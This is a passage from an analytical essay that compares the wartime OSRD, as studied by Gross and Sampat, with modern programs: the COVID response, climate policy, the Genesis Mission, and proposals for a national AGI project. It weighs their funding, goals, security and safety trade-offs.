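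Gross and Sampat cite a study by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, which found that the number of new clinical trials for other diseases fell by about 5 percent during the pandemic. The drop is modest, but the figure excludes laboratory work that researchers abandoned and projects they never started. Gross and Sampat would accept almost any disruption if a country's survival were at stake, and less disruption for less urgent problems.

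### Why they prefer OSRD to the Manhattan Project as a model

Gross and Sampat were not the first to doubt the Manhattan Project as a general model. David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin argued in 2010 that it was a poor guide to climate research, because the bomb had a single government customer and a specific technical goal. Gross and Sampat largely agree, but they think OSRD as a whole escapes much of this criticism. They compare the two with the Apollo moon program and with two modern problems:

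| | OSRD | Manhattan Project and Apollo | COVID-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specific technical solution | No | Yes | No | No |
| Customers | Many, within the military | Concentrated | Many | Many |
| Value of coordinating with other agencies and countries | High | Low | High | High |
| Users must change how they work | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large private role in putting the technology to use | No | No | In some areas | Yes |
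| Existing equipment to replace | Little | Little | Little | A lot |

On most of these points, COVID-19 looks more like the problem OSRD faced than like building the atomic bomb. Operation Warp Speed followed the Manhattan Project model and produced vaccines in record time, and Gross and Sampat agree that it succeeded. But in a 2023 summary for the London School of Economics, they write that there was "no Warp Speed for diagnostics, therapeutics, contact tracing", workplace safety or many other problems. Researchers crowded into some topics and neglected others, and nobody sorted the good evidence from the bad.

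This is a fair criticism of the overall response, but it goes a little too far on diagnostics and treatments, where RADx and ACTIV did some of what Gross and Sampat wanted. It also doesn't show that a broader agency would have done better. Warp Speed may have succeeded partly because it had one clear goal, and an organization responsible for vaccines, masks and schools might have handled all three less well. Gross and Sampat don't estimate what the neglected research would have been worth.

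Gross and Sampat acknowledge other limits to the comparison. Many of OSRD's methods are already part of the modern research system, which is far larger and more spread out than the one Bush had to organize. American politics was also more divided in 2020 than during the war, which made a single national effort harder to run.

The lack of a single military customer is probably the most serious difference. Gross and Sampat wrote in their 2021 paper that OSRD had one customer, the military, but in the later article they wrote that it had many, across the armed services and Allied governments. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the services wanted different things but their commanders could all order people to use what OSRD gave them. Soldiers disliked the malaria drug atabrine because of its side effects, and General Douglas MacArthur essentially ordered them to take it. Malaria cases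 had fallen sharply by 1944. COVID vaccines had to reach the public through the states and a fragmented health system, and most climate technology depends on private companies and households choosing to buy it.

Climate change also lacks the kind of urgency that made wartime cooperation possible. Gross and Sampat class it with poverty and Alzheimer's disease as a "grand challenge" rather than an immediate crisis, and leave open whether the wartime methods would work there.

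For true emergencies, Gross and Sampat suggest either a special agency that the government could activate when needed or emergency grant and contract rules at existing agencies. Their own history of OSRD raises a problem for the first idea. OSRD moved fast partly because it was new and had few rules, but a standby agency could accumulate rules over the years before its first crisis.

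## How the wartime model is used for AI programs, 2020 to 2026

Gross and Sampat have written very little about AI. They mention it in passing in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020), an early version of their study of how OSRD worked, which they revised in August 2021. They observe that policymakers treat the wartime effort as the standard reference for crises and "sometimes even non-crisis innovation policy". They give AI and clean energy as examples of non-crisis problems. The non-crisis label matters because they wrote their advice for emergencies, in which speed counts for more than cost.

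For their AI example, Gross and Sampat cite a 2020 document from the House Armed Services Committee, almost certainly the *Future of Defense Task Force Report 2020*. The task force, led by a Democrat and a Republican, wanted the United States to win the "artificial intelligence race" using the Manhattan Project as a model. The steps it listed under that recommendation were much smaller. For example, every major weapons program would have to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received money. The recommendation did not include a central laboratory or a crash budget, and elsewhere the task force acknowledged that private companies had overtaken the government in research.

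Gross later wrote about military AI on his own in *Comment on Scharre*, prepared for a 2024 conference on the economics of AI. He doubted that AI would soon change how wars are fought, because the weapons, sensors and software would all have to work together, and earlier Army and Coast Guard attempts at complex combined systems had collapsed. Citing his work with Sampat, he thought that such a change might have to wait for a crisis that forced the government to spend heavily, take more risks and reorganize. But the wartime programs had depended on existing science, talent and factories, so he advised building up data, computing power, skilled people and institutions before the next great-power conflict. He did not call for an AI Manhattan Project. Sampat does not seem to have written anything similar.

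### Bush's report and its successor

People who propose government AI programs rarely seem to use Gross and Sampat's research. The closest to an exception is Michael Kratsios's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a White House report on American research as a whole, with a chapter on AI. One of its 185 endnotes cites the brief on overhead payments that Gross and Sampat wrote with Pierre Azoulay, and another cites a working paper on the same subject by Azoulay and co-authors. None of the endnotes cites Gross and Sampat's studies of OSRD.

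In March 2025, President Trump wrote to Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, that he was giving him a task like the one Roosevelt had given Bush. Kratsios modeled his reply, a report published in July 2026, on Bush's *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He keeps Bush's principle that the government should support basic research, but drops the "linear model", in which discoveries pass from basic to applied research and then to industry, because he thinks that ideas now travel in both directions. He also wants the government to adjust to the growth of private research. American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and universities spend together.

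Bush wrote his 1945 report as a plan for peacetime, so Kratsios draws mostly on Bush's postwar planning. His main example of OSRD's wartime work is penicillin, which he treats as an early partnership between government, universities and companies. Kratsios wants dense clusters of research and manufacturing all over the country, but Gross and Sampat found that OSRD's money had lasting effects only in counties that were already among the most inventive.

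### The Genesis Mission beside OSRD

Kratsios emphasizes the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, and compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to apply AI to science, not to build a more powerful general AI system. The Department of Energy (DOE) is connecting supercomputers, AI models, scientific instruments and government data in a shared platform, which researchers will use to work on a list of national problems. Kratsios thinks the best candidates are problems with a huge number of possible answers, plenty of well-organized data and a clear way to measure progress. Predicting the shapes of proteins, which AI has already done very well, had all three.

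| | OSRD | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | Help win the war | Double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade |
| Problems | Dozens of weapons, devices and medical programs | 26 DOE challenges at first; 18 across the government listed in July 2026 |
| Money | Over $9 billion in 2022 dollars | More than $5 billion in announced commitments |
| Direction | Civilian scientists under Bush | The White House, DOE and more than 15 agencies |
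| Where the research happens | Universities and companies | National laboratories, universities and companies |
| Main users | The armed forces | Scientists, agencies, companies, patients and the military |

The executive order came with no new money. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that DOE was supposed to pay for the work by reorganizing its existing resources, which would leave less for some existing programs. By the middle of 2026, DOE had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited applications for another $294 million, according to the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the overhead brief. Most of this money came from DOE's regular budget.

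The program grew sharply on July 22, 2026. In *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the White House said that more than 15 agencies would now contribute money, data or facilities, and DOE announced that it had selected 278 projects. The White House did not break down the $5 billion by year or separate new money from old, so it is hard to compare with OSRD's budget. Even if it were all new money spent in one year, it would be a smaller share of the economy than OSRD's spending was. OSRD spent $142.5 million in fiscal year 1942–43, when the American economy produced a little under $200 billion a year. The same share of today's economy would be more than $20 billion for one year.

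The two programs also deal with companies in nearly opposite ways. OSRD paid companies' full costs to get their help. Genesis asks members of its consortium to contribute computing power, the use of AI models or staff expertise, and offers them access to DOE's data and facilities in return. At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, have signed agreements with DOE. DOE's science office has made awards through "other transactions", flexible agreements that can tie payment to milestones and are a reasonable modern counterpart to OSRD's research contract. Genesis relies heavily on DOE's 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the Manhattan Project, whereas OSRD ran no laboratories of its own.

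The government directs research more loosely than it did under Bush. Kratsios writes that it should "shape the arena rather than direct discovery". CSIS found no clear procedure for deciding whose problems should come first when agencies with different missions share one platform. It also noted two advantages that Bush had and Genesis lacks: the war weakened institutional resistance, and he could build new institutions instead of reforming old ones. Gross and Sampat likewise attribute some of OSRD's speed to the fact that it was new.

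Some Genesis projects do have a customer much like OSRD's. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons wants AI to speed up the testing of new materials and to help trace nuclear debris to its source, and it can use the results itself. But a new cancer drug still has to pass through trials, regulators, companies and hospitals, and utilities have to adopt any better software for the electrical grid. The wartime comparison therefore fits the weapons projects better than the civilian ones.

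### One goal or 26

Shortly before the July awards, the Institute for Progress objected that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". It wanted DOE to choose a few problems with measurable results, and to decide whether the challenges or the shared platform came first. It argued that a platform for all of science needs different investments from a program to clean up nuclear waste. DOE's own request for applications named 21 priority areas that only partly overlapped with the 26 challenges.

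OSRD ran dozens of programs at once and many succeeded, which is a good answer to the complaint that DOE has too many challenges. But every OSRD program had to pass Bush's test of helping to win the war, and the programs hardly had to compete for money. The $294 million that DOE first offered would have averaged about $11 million for each of its 26 challenges, so each added challenge would have left less for the others.

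OSRD's weapons work also responded mainly to military needs, while DOE drew most of its challenges from projects already under way at its laboratories. That gave Genesis a quick start but made it easier to relabel existing work as a national mission. Clear targets would help to distinguish a new mission from relabeled work. One of the nuclear energy challenges, for example, aims to double the speed of reactor projects and cut operating costs by more than half. A goal of doubling the productivity of all science is much harder to check, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

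The July expansion took the program further from the Institute's advice. The list is shorter, but it now ranges from childhood cancer and veterans' health to space data and weapons parts. The Institute recognized that narrowing it would be politically difficult, because laboratories that lost out could complain to their representatives in Congress. OSRD's leaders expected similar complaints when they concentrated their contracts, but they could justify the decision by pointing to the war.

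### Proposals to build advanced AI

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all areas of thinking. The recommendation was the first of 32, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The commission proposed multiyear contracts and a "DX" rating from the Pentagon, which would put the project ahead of most other customers for supplies.

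Others had already used the analogy in different ways. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for a program aimed at safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the government would take up AGI once scientists and officials agreed it was close, much as it had taken up the bomb. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Chessen and Martell preferred the Apollo program as a model because it involved much more of society.

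All of these proposals have to deal with the fact that private companies already have most of the money, machines and people. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have announced plans for a combined total of well over $600 billion in capital spending in 2026. Not all of that is for AI, but at this rate they spend the equivalent of OSRD's whole wartime budget in less than a week.

The Manhattan Project cost far more than OSRD, but the companies have outspent it too. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that the project's peak annual cost was 0.4 percent of the economy, equivalent to about $122 billion today. The equivalent for Apollo is $244 billion. In 2026, the four companies plan to spend far more than these two amounts combined.

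Berg and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, also estimated what a national project could achieve. They assumed that the government would pool private computing resources and that spending would stay at roughly the Apollo program's peak level for three years. They calculated that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. That is 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4, and would put the project around two years ahead of the existing trend. The project would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and they thought the government could arrange that.

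Since companies now spend more than Berg and Ho assumed, a national project would add more by pooling computing power than by spending more money. They estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring growth in training runs forward by about a year. They acknowledge that this may be optimistic, because larger training runs require preliminary experiments that take time regardless of the budget.

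Pooling the best staff and equipment of companies whose main business is AI for an AGI project would be much harder to negotiate than OSRD's contracts were. Several companies refused NDRC's first patent terms even though NDRC wanted only some of their researchers. The government could pay AI companies very generously or compel them to cooperate, but OSRD's rule of "no profit, no loss" would have little appeal to them.

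A single project might also reduce the number of approaches tried. OSRD deliberately backed five ways of making bomb material, and competing AI companies already make parallel attempts without government direction. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in the Hamiltonian Journal, the student Benson Pham suggests an industry-led consortium that would keep this competition. It would help companies get electricity and share computing power, and would fund safety research, but it could not develop AGI products itself. Pham models it on the War Production Board, the defense research agency DARPA and a 1980s semiconductor consortium. He does not use OSRD as a model, although DARPA, like OSRD, runs no laboratories and contracts out its research.

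### The case for an AGI project and the objections

Security is probably the best reason for the government to get involved. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, it gets the product without paying for the training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent such theft by well-resourced states. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. These are good reasons for the government to help protect the labs, but they don't show that it needs to own or merge them, since it could provide intelligence, vetting and secure facilities to companies that stayed independent.

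Supporters also argue that the United States has to reach AGI before China. Critics reply that governments have been wrong about such races before. American scientists started on the bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany decided against a full-scale program in 1942, and the Americans carried on after Germany surrendered. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but in 1961 intelligence analysts estimated that it had four. A mistaken race over AI could bring dangerous systems sooner and lead the other side to race too.

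China is a serious competitor in AI. Pham points out that its best models, once years behind American ones, are now only months behind, and that in 2025 Beijing set up a $138 billion, twenty-year fund for advanced technologies including AI. This is evidence of strong state support for the industry, but not of a single crash program for AGI. American companies are already racing each other. A national project could remove some of that pressure, but if it worked as Berg and Ho expect, it would also bring more powerful models sooner.

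Secrecy is a further difficulty, because a project designed to keep out spies would also keep out most independent researchers who might notice its mistakes. Secrecy also harms later research, as Gross found with wartime patents. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* presents the Army's extensive counterintelligence operation to protect the bomb project as an example for today, but Soviet spies still got through, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Advocates can fairly answer that even a delay of a few years would be valuable. That delay would be harder to achieve with AI, because a thief can copy a model's weights, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build factories to make its bomb material.

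A national project's effect on safety would depend on why the government created it. With no domestic rival, its leaders could stop and test a dangerous model, which a company might hesitate to do for fear of losing customers. But leaders who had promised to beat China would have a strong reason to keep going, and the commission's proposal emphasizes racing. A project devoted to safety research would avoid much of this conflict. Companies also have less reason to fund that research, since their competitors would share the benefits.

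Finally, it would be hard to know when an AGI project had finished. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb that exploded, while experts still disagree about what counts as AGI. The physicists also had a good theory of how a bomb would work before the government built the factories. CSIS argues that AI is in a similar position, because companies are refining known mathematics and model designs. That fairly describes how they have improved recent models, but officials can't use it to work out how much more computing power AGI would take, or how to control it.
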